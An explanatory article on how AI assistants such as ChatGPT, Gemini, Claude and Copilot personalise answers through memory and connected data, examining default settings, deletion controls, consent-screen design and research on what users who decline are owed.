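# Opt-in personalisation of AI assistants: consent, autonomy and the treatment of users who decline

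## What personalisation is and what opting in means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each one runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text until it can continue almost any text sensibly. On its own, the model has no information about who is typing, so two people who send the same question get much the same kind of answer. Personalisation means changing an assistant's behaviour for one user based on information that the provider holds or infers about that user. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), defines it in nearly the same way and adds that the tailoring happens when the model answers, not when developers train it.

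Personalisation is opt-in when it stays off until the user takes a clear action to turn it on. Whether that action is a free choice depends on how the provider asks and on what happens to people who say no. A decliner is a user who refuses, or who agrees and later withdraws.

### What the assistant has to go on

Written instructions are the most transparent input. ChatGPT has a "custom instructions" field, which OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as direct guidance about what the assistant should know and how it should respond. The user writes all of it and can reread it at any time.

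Saved memories are short notes, such as a name, a diet or a trip in July, that the provider stores and reuses in later conversations. OpenAI's help page *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes them as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". But *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 84 of 2,050 memory entries, about 4%, followed an explicit request; the system had created the rest unprompted. The entries came from people who had requested their ChatGPT data under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and donated it to research. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", which misses requests phrased in other ways, but the search would have to have missed a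 great many to change the overall finding.

Past chats can also shape an answer without any separate note. In OpenAI's example, a user who once mentioned liking Thai food later asks what to have for lunch. Connected data adds information from the user's other accounts, including emails that nobody wrote with an assistant in mind. Google's version, Personal Intelligence, can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a user who wants restaurants near the hotel on a coming trip. The system looks up the hotel booking and the flight's arrival time, then checks past restaurant reservations for the user's tastes.

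Inferred traits are conclusions that the user may never have stated, and they can be wrong. Google's own list of known faults includes two examples. A receipt for heavy metal tickets can lead Gemini to suggest more concerts, when the tickets were a present for the user's brother, and it may propose an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. ChatGPT's memories seem to stay closer to what users say. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of entries to be directly grounded in what the user had written, but 52% held psychological information, such as a fear of failure over career decisions, and 7% fell into the GDPR's specially protected categories, mostly health. The 7% is rough, because a language model did the labelling and agreed with the human annotators only about 74% of the time on the legal categories. Some inferences are never put into words. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's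 (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, describe "user modelling", in which software compresses a person's behaviour into a string of numbers. That makes it hard to show users what the provider has concluded about them.

The last input, fine-tuning on a user's feedback, is the exception to the rule about timing, because it changes what the system has learned. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The method gives each user *u* an embedding *e_u*, a learned block of numbers that software places before the question as if it were ten extra tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The embedding is *e_u = V · w_u*, where *V* is a bank of components shared by all users and *w_u* holds this user's weights. Training devotes a share *α* of its objective to predicting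 each person's preferences from their own embedding, and the remaining *1 − α* to predicting the same preferences from a generic embedding, *e_0*, which the system uses for anyone it does not know. In blind comparisons, participants clearly preferred the fine-tuned models to a generic one and to one that received a description of the user. But the individually fitted model beat a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings by only a small margin, which suggests that most of the gain came from having many people's feedback rather than this person's.

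### How the information reaches the model

As Kirk and colleagues note in the PRISM-X paper, commercial assistants mostly personalise by putting text about the user into the system prompt, the block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. This is simpler than fine-tuning. The provider's software searches the stored material for anything relevant to the user's question and copies the results, or a standing summary, into the prompt. The model then reads the prompt and the question as one text and answers. The software has to be selective because there is often too much material to copy. Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens at once, but Venkatachary says that one person's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude.

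Suppose a user asks for a weekly meal plan. With no personal text in the prompt, the model might offer seven popular dinners for four people, including a chicken curry and a salmon dish. If the software first adds to the prompt that the user is vegetarian, cooks for two and gets home late on Tuesdays, the same model can drop the meat, halve the quantities and put leftovers on Tuesday. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, describes a similar test, which checks whether ChatGPT gives vegetarian options when a vegetarian user asks for meal-prep suggestions.

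The announcement also includes real pairs of answers. In one, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out which parts fit together; with memory, it names a trigger for the diver's own camera and housing. OpenAI chose these examples to show the feature at its best, and in both cases the user could have got much of the benefit by typing one more sentence. Memory helps more when the user forgets to repeat something, such as an allergy when asking for a meal plan. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, notes that an assistant cut off from everything personal may break a limit that the user assumed it would respect.

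Users do not normally see the inserted text, but Akbulut and colleagues print in full the text they used in an experiment. For one group of participants, a model summarised answers to a long questionnaire in plain English (a self-rating of four out of five for focus became "often stays on task"), and the software placed the summary between markers labelled as user context. The researchers instructed the assistant to tailor its replies and not to state directly that it had access to the survey. They debriefed everyone afterwards, but the experiment shows how easily a personalised answer can look like an ordinary one.

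The model's instructions also determine how strongly personal information affects its answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes two sample prompts, and a user who turned memory on could get either. The milder prompt supplies the twenty stored memories most similar to the question and instructs the model to use them where relevant. The aggressive prompt instructs it to always look for connections to the user's life, and to omit a memory only if it is completely unrelated and forcing it in would be "actively misleading".

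### Three purposes, three choices

An AI assistant's provider can use the fact that a user is vegetarian in at least three ways: to improve the user's meal plan, to help advertisers choose which products to show beside it, and to train its next model. The first benefits the user directly. The other two mainly benefit advertisers and the provider, though better models may eventually help everyone. A user who agrees to one use may not want the others, so users need a separate choice for each.

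Advertising gives the provider a reason to want more information than good answers require. Sampson and Bogen note that targeted advertising has already drawn scrutiny for relying on race, gender or health, directly or through proxies, and they urge policymakers to ask how personalised assistants will make money.

ChatGPT has a training setting, separate from personalisation, called "Improve the model for everyone". When it is on, OpenAI may use a personal account's chats and remembered information to improve its models. According to Venkatachary, Gemini does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but Google does train on prompts and responses, and on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped produce an answer. If a user connects Gmail to get better restaurant tips, part of an email can therefore become training data.

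### Why a switch is not yet consent

Providers can handle user choice in three ways. Under opt-in, the feature stays off until the user turns it on. Google says the connected-app settings in Gemini work this way. Under opt-out, the feature is on from the start and the user may turn it off, so people who never open the settings count as having accepted. In the third case, the user has no choice. For example, OpenAI states that some limited uses of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations continue even when Memory is off. The next section covers which of these applies to each feature of today's assistants.

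Opt-in is the most protective of the three, but it only means that personalisation is off until the user turns it on. Consent, in the ordinary sense, means knowingly and freely agreeing to a particular use, and the legal tests build on that idea. Turning personalisation on can fall short of consent in several ways.

A user who turns memory on in January agrees to a category of information, which the system then fills for months. If 96% of memory entries are created without a request, as Dash and colleagues found, the user has decided on almost none of them individually. Users also find it hard to object to what they cannot see. OpenAI lets them read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and often lists sources under a personalised answer, but it warns that the summary can omit details and that the sources may not show every factor behind a response.

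An on/off switch also gives users too few choices. People who confide in an assistant may want it to ask before raising a certain subject, or never to use some facts in its replies, even without mentioning them. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) lists both as permissions that earlier research on memory does not address.

Users don't want to approve every note an assistant keeps about them, and asking permission at each step would probably teach them to click without reading. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, offer a workable middle course. Preferences about tone, length or format can often be used under light controls, while health, political or religious inferences and predictions about emotional state call for stronger consent. On this view, an assistant planning meals could use the note "cooks for two" without a formal request, but would need stronger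 consent to use "is probably trying to lose weight". They also propose that users be able to inspect, correct, delete or limit any persistent information that shapes the system's behaviour.

### The problem as Kirk and colleagues stated it in 2023

Much of this was foreseeable before any major assistant had a memory. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) was written when, by its own account, personalised models had yet to reach public products like ChatGPT. It criticised developers for letting a small number of paid raters, often fewer than a hundred and mostly in the United States, set the manners and values of systems for everyone. One alternative was to let each user's feedback shape the model, which could then adapt to the user's values, narrower preferences about style, or facts about the user's life. The paper includes a taxonomy of the possible consequences.

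| Level | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency; utility; autonomy; empathy and companionship | Effort of giving feedback; addiction and over-reliance; homogenisation and reinforced bias; essentialism and profiling; anthropomorphism; loss of privacy |
| Society | Inclusion and accessibility; diversity and representation; democratisation and participation; labour productivity | Unequal access; polarisation; malicious use; labour displacement; environmental harm |

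Several entries describe good and bad effects of the same mechanism. For example, users can more easily become dependent on a more useful assistant or mistake a warmer one for a friend.

Kirk and colleagues count autonomy among the benefits of personalisation, although critics of targeted advertising and recommender systems usually accuse personalisation of eroding it. They argue that the effect depends on how power is divided between the user and the algorithm, and that a person who steers the system may come to regard it as their own. They add that this benefit arises only with sufficient protections on how the provider collects personal data, because autonomy relies on "unpressured" engagement. The corresponding risk is profiling, in which a system guesses someone's values from their demographics or location and so sorts them into a category without their consent. The 2023 paper does not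 spell out what counts as pressure, although its condition for autonomy depends on it.

"Personalisation within Bounds" proposes a policy framework with three tiers. Tier One contains immutable restrictions on output that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist content, and the company that supplies the model must enforce them. At Tier Two, that company or the maker of an application built on the model may add rules, for instance that the assistant must present several viewpoints on contentious topics. At Tier Three, users decide what kind of responses they want within those bounds. No lower tier can override a higher one, so a user cannot use personalisation to get bomb-making advice.

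The framework sensibly addresses what a personalised model may produce. It offers much less guidance on what the provider may collect, and no tier covers a user who wants no personalisation. Even the risk of unequal access concerns people who cannot afford or reach the technology, not those who choose not to use it.

### What has changed since

Companies quickly added personalisation to their assistants. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024 and began to draw on past chats in April 2025. The June 2026 update based the whole memory system on a background process that the company calls "dreaming", which works through many conversations and keeps a current picture of the user. Google released Personal Intelligence as a beta in January 2026.

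In 2023, Kirk and colleagues mainly envisaged giving each user a branch of the model learned from their ratings. Assistants were instead personalised with inserted text, which requires no ratings. This reduced one of their concerns, the unpaid labour of giving feedback, but increased another, because a system that gathers its material from ordinary conversation leaves the user with fewer decisions to make. Automatic memory largely infers what users prefer. In the follow-up experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that participants viewed methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles less favourably than methods that ask people for them.

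It also makes refusal a practical matter for very large numbers of people, who can lose out in two ways if they decline. The forgone gain is the difference in quality between the personalised service and the generic service, which is the best service the provider could offer at the same cost without the user's personal information. A penalty is any further drop in quality from the generic service to what the decliner actually receives. For example, a provider imposes a penalty if it also takes away features that never needed the information.

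## What today's assistants switch on by default, and how users can undo it

When someone first opens Gemini or Claude with a personal account, memory is already on, and they have to find a setting to decline it. Connected data is mostly opt-in, so users have to link their email or photos before the assistant can read them. But they can go for years without deciding about the record that builds up from their ordinary conversations.

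### Where the switches start

Anthropic's help page for Claude, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, gives the most detailed account of defaults. Memory is on by default for every personal plan, free or paid. Search of past chats is also on by default for the paying users who have it. For business customers, the default depends on when the organisation joined Claude. In most organisations that joined on or after 31 October 2026, memory is on for each member unless that person previously turned it off with the same account. In older organisations it stays off until the member turns it on, so two people on the same business plan can have opposite defaults. Memory is not on by default in organisations under HIPAA (the US health-privacy law), on government platforms or in Claude for Teachers.

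OpenAI explains each of ChatGPT's memory settings but does not say whether they are on or off by default on an ordinary account. It states a memory default only for healthcare and regulated enterprise workspaces, where the newer memory system is off until an administrator makes it available and the member opts in.

Microsoft also doesn't state the defaults for the Copilot version it released on 18 August 2026. Its instructions cover only how to turn off saved memories and data sharing with Bing, Edge and MSN, which suggests that both start on. They cover how to turn on the import of browser data from Edge. According to *Enable or Disable Copilot Personalization and Memory*, a guide on a user forum, personalisation and memory were on by default in the previous version.

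| Assistant | Memory and past chats at first use | Connected data at first use | Differences by plan or country |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI gives no default for ordinary accounts | Off until the user connects an app such as Gmail | Newer memory system off in healthcare and regulated workspaces; parents can manage memory on linked teen accounts |
| Gemini | On | Off until the user connects apps | App connections began with US subscribers; the April 2026 expansion left out the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK |
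| Claude | On, except for sensitive topics | Chats that use linked financial accounts stay out of memory | Business default depends on the organisation's age; search of past chats needs a paid plan |
| Copilot | Probably on | Bing, Edge and MSN data probably on; Edge browser import off | Browser import for personal accounts based in the US, and for work or school accounts |

Settings with similar names can control different things. Some ChatGPT users see two switches, "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history". Turning off saved memories also turns off chat history, but a user can turn off chat history alone and keep saved memories. Copilot has a "Saved memories" switch and another called "One shared experience", which lets activity on Bing or MSN shape Copilot's answers and lets a Copilot chat about a holiday, for example, change what MSN shows. Copilot has a separate setting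 for ads.

Claude also limits what it remembers by subject. By default it stores nothing about health, race, religion, politics, gender identity and similar matters. The first time it leaves something out for this reason, a one-time notice offers the user the option to include such topics. If the user accepts, another notice appears each time Claude saves something about them. Claude does not save some facts even at the user's request, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. This is close to the graduated consent that Zhou and colleagues proposed. However, it depends on software distinguishing sensitive remarks from ordinary ones, and a note that someone cooks without salt may also reveal something about their blood pressure.

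Microsoft is stricter and says Copilot does not remember any demographic or other sensitive data. Google does not treat such data separately. With Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from the user's chats to personalise answers.

### Gemini's two designs

Google introduced learning from past chats in 2025 under the name Personal Context and turned it on by default. It did the same when the feature reached Britain in April 2026. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* says the default is meant to give users more relevant responses. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* describes the same default for the rest of Europe.

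Gemini's Personal Intelligence is opt-in. Woodward (2026) announced it for the United States in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* and promised that users would control exactly which apps to link. An eligible user sees a card in the app and, after tapping "Get started", can connect all the available apps at once, only some of them, or none. Google Photos also requires the user to turn on Face Groups (which sorts pictures by the people in them), indicate which face is theirs, and let Google estimate where pictures without a location were taken.

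When Google launched Personal Intelligence, it disconnected Gmail or Photos for users who had linked them under an earlier integration. They had to reconnect the apps themselves if they wanted to use them again. The earlier permission let Gemini look something up on request, while the new one lets it combine information across accounts and draw conclusions about the user, so it was appropriate to leave users to decide again.

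The distinction between the two designs makes some sense, because people type their chats to Gemini and may expect it to use them, whereas they wrote their emails to somebody else. But a chat can reveal more than an inbox, and a user who asks about a rash has not obviously agreed to receive health-conscious recipe suggestions later.

Google now uses the name "Personal Intelligence" both for the feature it prompts users to turn on and for learning from past chats, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* (2026) describes pressing "Not now" after several prompts and believing that Personal Intelligence was entirely off. Learning from past chats was still on, under its own switch on the same settings page. The writer had used it for months and was content to keep it, but someone who wanted no personalisation could easily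 have pressed "Not now" and left it on.

The default is also hard to reconcile with Google's legal position in Europe. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists Memory among the features for which the company relies on the user's consent under EU and UK law. It also lists the use of past conversations to customise answers under "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require the user's agreement. A person who has never opened the settings has not consented in any ordinary sense, unless Google asks at some other point. Google announced the default in April and the notice dates from October, so the company may have changed its practice in between.

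A permission can also expand after the user gives it. At launch, Personal Intelligence did not work in Gemini Live, the assistant's voice version. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026), Live later gained access to memories and some connected apps under the permissions that users had already chosen for text chats. In October 2026, the permission's effects extended to advertising. Sattelberg (2026), in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, reported that the targeting applies if Personal Intelligence is on, and Mehrotra (2026), in *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads*, described it as an exception for connected AI search data. By autumn, the setting therefore covered more than a user who turned it on in January to get restaurant tips had agreed to.

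By April, Google had also expanded the feature to paying subscribers everywhere except the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, and planned to add free users within weeks, according to *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide*. At that point, European users had the design that is on by default but not the one that asks users first.

Gemini's access to Gmail also depends on the Keep activity setting, which saves chats to the user's Google account and lets Google train models on them. Turning the setting off disconnects Gmail and the other Workspace apps, and turning it back on restores Gemini's access to every app the user had connected before. Someone who only wants to save chats again may therefore give Gemini access to their inbox again without meaning to.

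### Removing one fact

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that they are thinking of leaving their job, and ChatGPT saves this as a memory. Removing it later is difficult because OpenAI stores the memory as a separate copy from the conversation it came from.

Turning Memory off stops ChatGPT from using a remembered fact to personalise answers, but the conversation it came from stays in the user's history. If the user turns Memory on again, ChatGPT may derive the same fact from that conversation. The "Don't mention this again" option in the memory summary makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but deletes nothing. To remove the fact, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the conversation, because deleting one leaves the other in place, and then check archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps for other mentions. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for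 up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

Claude makes the effect of turning memory off clearer. The user must choose between pausing memory, which keeps the existing entries but stops Claude using them, and resetting it, which permanently deletes them. Claude does not add conversations held during a pause to memory, even after the user resumes it. As with ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it, so the user has to delete those one by one from a list of topics.

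Employees have less control. If their employer turns off Claude's memory for the whole organisation, the entries stay in storage, but employees cannot view or delete them until the employer turns memory back on. Employers cannot read or edit an individual's memories through these controls, although the entries appear in data exports.

Turning off memory has different effects in different versions of Copilot, so users can't assume that what they learned from an earlier version still applies. In the older app, Microsoft told users that turning off personalisation and memory would make Copilot forget its memories of their conversations. In the new app, turning off saved memories leaves them all in place until the user presses "Delete all memories". In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version inside Word and other office software, turning off personalisation from chat history deletes what Copilot has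 inferred, but Microsoft restores the deleted memories if the user turns the setting back on within 30 days.

To stop Gemini from using a fact it found in an email, the user has to both disconnect Gmail and delete any old chats that may repeat the fact. Otherwise, Gemini can find the email again or draw on those chats. Deleting the email itself may take days to have any effect.

Users cannot delete every copy of their chats. Google's reviewers read a sample of chats to improve its services, and the company keeps those chats for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, a user can delete activity to prevent its use in future product improvement. Deletion does not change models that Google has already trained on that activity.

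Before training on answers that drew on connected apps, Google reduces the personal information in them or applies techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's data changes the result much. But when an email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" that Google trains on may be the email itself.

### Temporary chats

Users who foresee the problem can hold a conversation outside memory. Assistants differ in whether they use what they already have on the user in such a chat, whether they add anything new, and whether the provider keeps a record. The feature names are a poor guide to these differences.

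A temporary chat in ChatGPT adds nothing to memory, but it can use existing memories. As OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains, the user must select "Unpersonalized" before the first message to prevent this, and cannot change the choice afterwards. OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat that can add to memory, even if it began unpersonalised.

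Gemini users can turn off Personal Intelligence for a single chat. Gemini then answers without using past chats or connected apps, but Google still saves the conversation and can use it to personalise later ones. A user who wants to ask about a divorce without affecting future answers needs a temporary chat instead. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and does not use them for training, but people at Google may read them to protect the service and its users.

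When a user turns memory off for one chat, Claude neither uses memory nor adds to it. The chat stays in the user's history, though, and Claude can find it later when searching past chats. An incognito chat also stays out of the history and those searches. On business plans, Anthropic keeps incognito chats for at least 30 days and the account's owners can export them, so they are not hidden from an employer.

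### An editable summary

All these steps depend on users knowing what the assistant has stored. Until recently, Gemini users mostly had to ask it, and Ellis (2026) found in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* that its answers were inconsistent and sometimes incomplete. In November 2026 Google began releasing a "Memory summary" that gathers the information on one page. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) lists its categories as background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit the text directly, type an instruction such as "remove this", or look through a history of changes.

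Google officially limits the summary to adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan and use Gemini in English, but Keverenge and Ellis both found it working outside the US on free accounts, through the website. If Google enforces its limits, many people will have memory on by default without the best tool for inspecting it. The summary also works only when Memory is on, so people cannot use it to check before agreeing.

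Ellis tested deletion by asking Gemini to remove the fact that Ellis had two cats. Afterwards Gemini could not answer how many cats Ellis had, but it retained the fact that Ellis had changed something in the summary about cats. Such a trace would matter more if the deleted entry concerned a pregnancy or a former partner, because it would reveal much of what the user had removed.

Editing is the most direct way to correct Gemini while keeping personalisation. Ellis gives three steps for removing everything: turning off Memory, deleting the chats and turning off Keep activity. Gemini has no single button that does all three. ChatGPT has a "Delete and turn off memory" button, which clears the remembered information in the summary but does not delete past chats.

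ChatGPT users may have to choose between a better memory and one that is easier to check. The older system keeps an explicit list of items instead of a broad summary, so users can see whether a particular item is there. Where OpenAI offers both systems, users can switch back to the older one.

### Why leaving gets costlier

An assistant's memory is of little use on the first day and becomes more useful with each month. Suppose a user has ten conversations a week, and memory saves half a minute of explanation in each one after a month and two minutes after a year. Switching to a rival that has no information about the user would add five minutes of explanation a week after a month, or twenty after a year, until the rival caught up. These numbers are invented, but as long as the assistant keeps learning useful things, a rival has to be better by a growing margin to justify the switch.

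A user who stays but turns memory off also loses the accumulated context, so a default of "on" matters more than it appears to. Users lose least by refusing at the start, before they have seen either the benefits or the contents of the record. By the time they have read the summary and found something disturbing in it, refusing means giving up a year of context. A pause option helps because they can try working without memory and then go back. Keeping the data after memory is turned off is worse for privacy but makes the decision easier to reverse. Claude at least leaves that trade-off to the user by offering both pause and reset.

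Providers have an interest in making it easier for users to leave competitors. In its UK announcement, Google acknowledged that starting over with an unfamiliar assistant "can feel daunting" and offered two ways to bring old memories to Gemini. Users can paste a prompt supplied by Gemini into their old assistant, which writes a summary of what it has on them, and then paste that summary into Gemini. They can also upload their whole chat history as a ZIP file. Claude also offers import and export, though Anthropic still calls the feature experimental.

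Users can easily read the pasted summary before sharing it, but it contains only what the old assistant reports, and Ellis's experience with Gemini suggests that such reports can be incomplete. The ZIP file is more complete but riskier, since few people will reread years of conversations before uploading it. Google saves imported material with the user's other activity and uses it in the same ways, including to train models. If a user who refused training at the old provider uploads the file with Keep activity on, Google could train its models on those same conversations.

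An import also leaves the original record in place, so the old provider still has everything until the user completes the deletion steps there. These tools make it easier to change providers, but they don't make it any easier to stop being remembered altogether.

### Other people's information

What an assistant remembers about a user often includes information about other people. Claude's everyday memory includes the people in the user's work and life. Google gives a sibling's name as an example of what a user can import. Personal Intelligence goes further, as Google says its purpose includes insights about the user's relationships and the "people in your world".

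A user's photos and contacts can give Google information about other people, who take no part in the decision to share it. Depending on the user's settings, Google uses photos to infer the user's relationships to the people in them, and works out where the user has been by linking the user's face to locations and times. Contacts include phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, though for now only US subscribers to Google's most expensive plan can connect them.

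The problem is most acute with email, because the other person wrote the text. A woman might turn off every kind of personalisation in her own account, then email her brother about a biopsy. Suppose he has connected Gmail and asks Gemini to help plan his week. Despite her settings, Gemini may then draw on her message, and if the message is short, all of it may enter the material that Google uses for training and human review.

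Google's privacy notice bases the processing of other people's data, such as an email from a named contact, on legitimate interests rather than consent. European law may give the contact the right to object or to have an inaccurate answer corrected, and Google provides a form for such requests, but the contact would first have to find out how their data had been used. Google also advises users not to connect apps that contain personal or confidential information they would not want it to use for training. Almost any inbox contains such information, much of it from other people, so a user who followed this advice strictly could hardly connect Gmail.

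Filters for sensitive topics may not solve this either. Anthropic says Claude's cover "your health" and similar matters, so it is unclear whether they cover a sister's biopsy. A simpler protection would be to let the assistant read an email to answer a question but save nothing from that conversation. Anthropic already takes this approach with linked financial accounts. Once Claude has used them in a chat, it is not supposed to add anything from that chat to memory or search the chat later.

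## How the request for consent is made and what users understand

Connected data is off in Gemini until the user agrees to it, and Google may ask more than once. Android Central's writer, a paying subscriber, saw the same pop-up a few times on different devices in the weeks after the launch on 14 January 2026. The pop-up's headline was "Supercharge Gemini with Personal Intelligence", and its buttons were "Get Started" and "Not now".

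This request is fair in some ways. The feature stays off until the user acts, both buttons are on the first screen, and refusing takes one tap. But the headline promotes the feature without explaining what it does with email and photos, and neither button lets the user refuse permanently, because "Not now" only postpones the question.

Repeated requests favour acceptance because they stop only when the user says yes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reluctant user has a 10% chance of accepting each time the pop-up appears, whether from fatigue, an accidental tap or a passing mood. The chance of accepting at least once in *n* prompts is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 41% after five prompts and 65% after ten. Some people will instead become more resistant when asked again, but a provider that keeps asking will tend to collect agreements from people who would usually say no.

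### What experiments on consent screens found

Small changes to a consent form can greatly change how many people agree. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had taken an online health survey whether they wanted to be notified about more surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to receive notices, while 96% counted as agreeing when they had to tick a box to avoid them. Ticking a box takes about a second, so effort alone can hardly explain the gap. Some people probably didn't read the line, and others may have taken the default as a recommendation.

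Cookie banners ask website visitors to accept tracking. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested eight banner designs on 40 people during ordinary browsing. ("Dark patterns" are designs that steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make.) Removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and adding more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

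That sample was small, but a much larger field study had similar results. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the banner shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website. Visitors accepted tracking more often when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% would accept third-party cookies if the site asked about each purpose with nothing ticked in advance. Many visitors ignore banners, so this figure, like the 96%, partly reflects inaction.

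On iPhones, Apple controls how other companies ask for permission to track users. Since 2021, apps have had to show a standard window with the options "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow" before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. An app can show the window only once, and a refusal stands until the user changes it in the phone's settings. In the first year, the analytics firm Flurry estimated the worldwide acceptance rate at about a quarter, while its competitor AppsFlyer reported more than 40%. Such estimates depend heavily on which apps and users a firm counts.

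These acceptance rates probably don't carry over to assistants. Tracking by advertisers does little for the person who agrees to it, whereas an assistant with a record of a user's nut allergy can give better answers, so more people should want personalisation. The effects of layout are more likely to carry over, because they depend more on haste and inattention than on what the company is offering. Gemini's pop-up puts the refusal on the first screen, which avoids the worst design in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment. Apple still treats a refusal with more respect in its window, probably in part because it writes the question for other companies, while Google writes its own and benefits when users agree.

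### Five conditions for consent

Im, Dimond and colleagues (2021), in *Yes*, set out a standard for consent that requires more than a refusal button. Consent must be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. They based the standard on affirmative consent, which feminist activists and legal scholars developed for sexual relations and which does not treat silence or a lack of resistance as a yes. Im and colleagues wrote about social media and warn that the framework works best for dealings between people, but *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024) applies the same five conditions to services that collect data from their users. Those services are much closer to an assistant's provider.

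Consent is voluntary if the person gives it freely and, in Im and colleagues' version, with enthusiasm. The default must also be "no". Gemini's connected apps meet that requirement, and someone who accepts at the first prompt may well be enthusiastic, though a yes at the sixth prompt is more doubtful. Learning from past chats fails the test of voluntary consent because it is on before anyone agrees.

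Informed consent requires correct information in a form people can use, and a headline about supercharging Gemini gives them very little. In its longer launch post, Google argued that users don't have to send their data anywhere new because Google already has it. Android Central found this argument fairly persuasive. It is a reasonable point about security, but it doesn't address the new conclusions Gemini can draw by combining the data. Nobody who agreed in January could have known about the later extension to advertising.

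The prompt does better on reversal, since users can disconnect an app at any time, although removing a fact that Gemini has already used takes several more steps. It is also fairly specific, with a separate switch for each app. But each switch controls a source of data, and users may care more about what the data is used for. Someone might want Gemini to find a flight time in Gmail but not to infer from the same inbox who their closest friends are.

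Consent is unburdensome when the process is not so demanding that a person "gives in and says 'yes'" despite preferring to refuse. A single tap on "Not now" easily meets this standard, but having to tap it repeatedly on each of the user's devices starts to fail it.

### Where the conditions conflict

More specific choices create more work for users. Separate choices for six apps and three purposes would require eighteen switches, and approving each memory would be more specific still. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues examined, all of which included at least one saved memory, ChatGPT saved something after about one message in eleven. The rate across all conversations would be lower, but if users clicked through frequent approval requests without reading them, their consent would become less informed as it became more specific. Im and colleagues accept that complicated, multi-step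 consent everywhere would impose "extraordinary costs" on users.

Keeping consent reversible can also conflict with keeping it low-effort. Im and colleagues propose periodic checks, because people's wishes change and past consent should not bind them forever. Gemini's repeated pop-ups are also periodic checks, but they go to people who have not turned the feature on. A provider that wanted to keep consent current would ask people who had agreed whether they still did, at least as often as it asked the others to reconsider.

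Users could make specific choices with less work by setting rules once for whole categories. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 cases from 146 US users who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. The researchers sorted the cases into 15 categories. Some, such as health and religion, are familiar from privacy law, but others, such as negative self-image and emotionally vulnerable moments, are not. Context also matters within a category. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

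The researchers then built Fence, a filter that keeps conversations in the chosen categories out of memory. Users review the 15 categories once, all preselected for protection, and software classifies every later conversation. The assistant can still use a sensitive remark to answer the current question. If the filter blocks something the user wants remembered, the user can release that conversation.

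Xu and colleagues compared Fence with ordinary deletion after the fact. Fifteen people did the same task with each system, in an order that varied between participants. The participants found Fence more usable and trustworthy, and said they understood better what the system would remember. They liked making the effort once, at the start, instead of after each disclosure, so their preference was not simply about saving effort. But the trial covered only first impressions of a simulated account, and everyone in it had already wanted an assistant to forget something, so they were likely to appreciate such a tool.

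Fence also relies on a default. Some people will leave all 15 boxes ticked without thinking, and they may lose useful memories because the filter excludes a whole conversation when one remark matches. This is usually less harmful than storing something they wanted to keep out, since they can repeat a missing fact when they need it.

Other designs warn people during the conversation. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a panel in a simulated ChatGPT that combines a warning with an anonymising tool and shortcuts to the privacy settings. The user can edit the message or send it anyway. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, recommends a brief notice whenever the system stores something, stating the category, the purpose and how long the provider expects to keep it.

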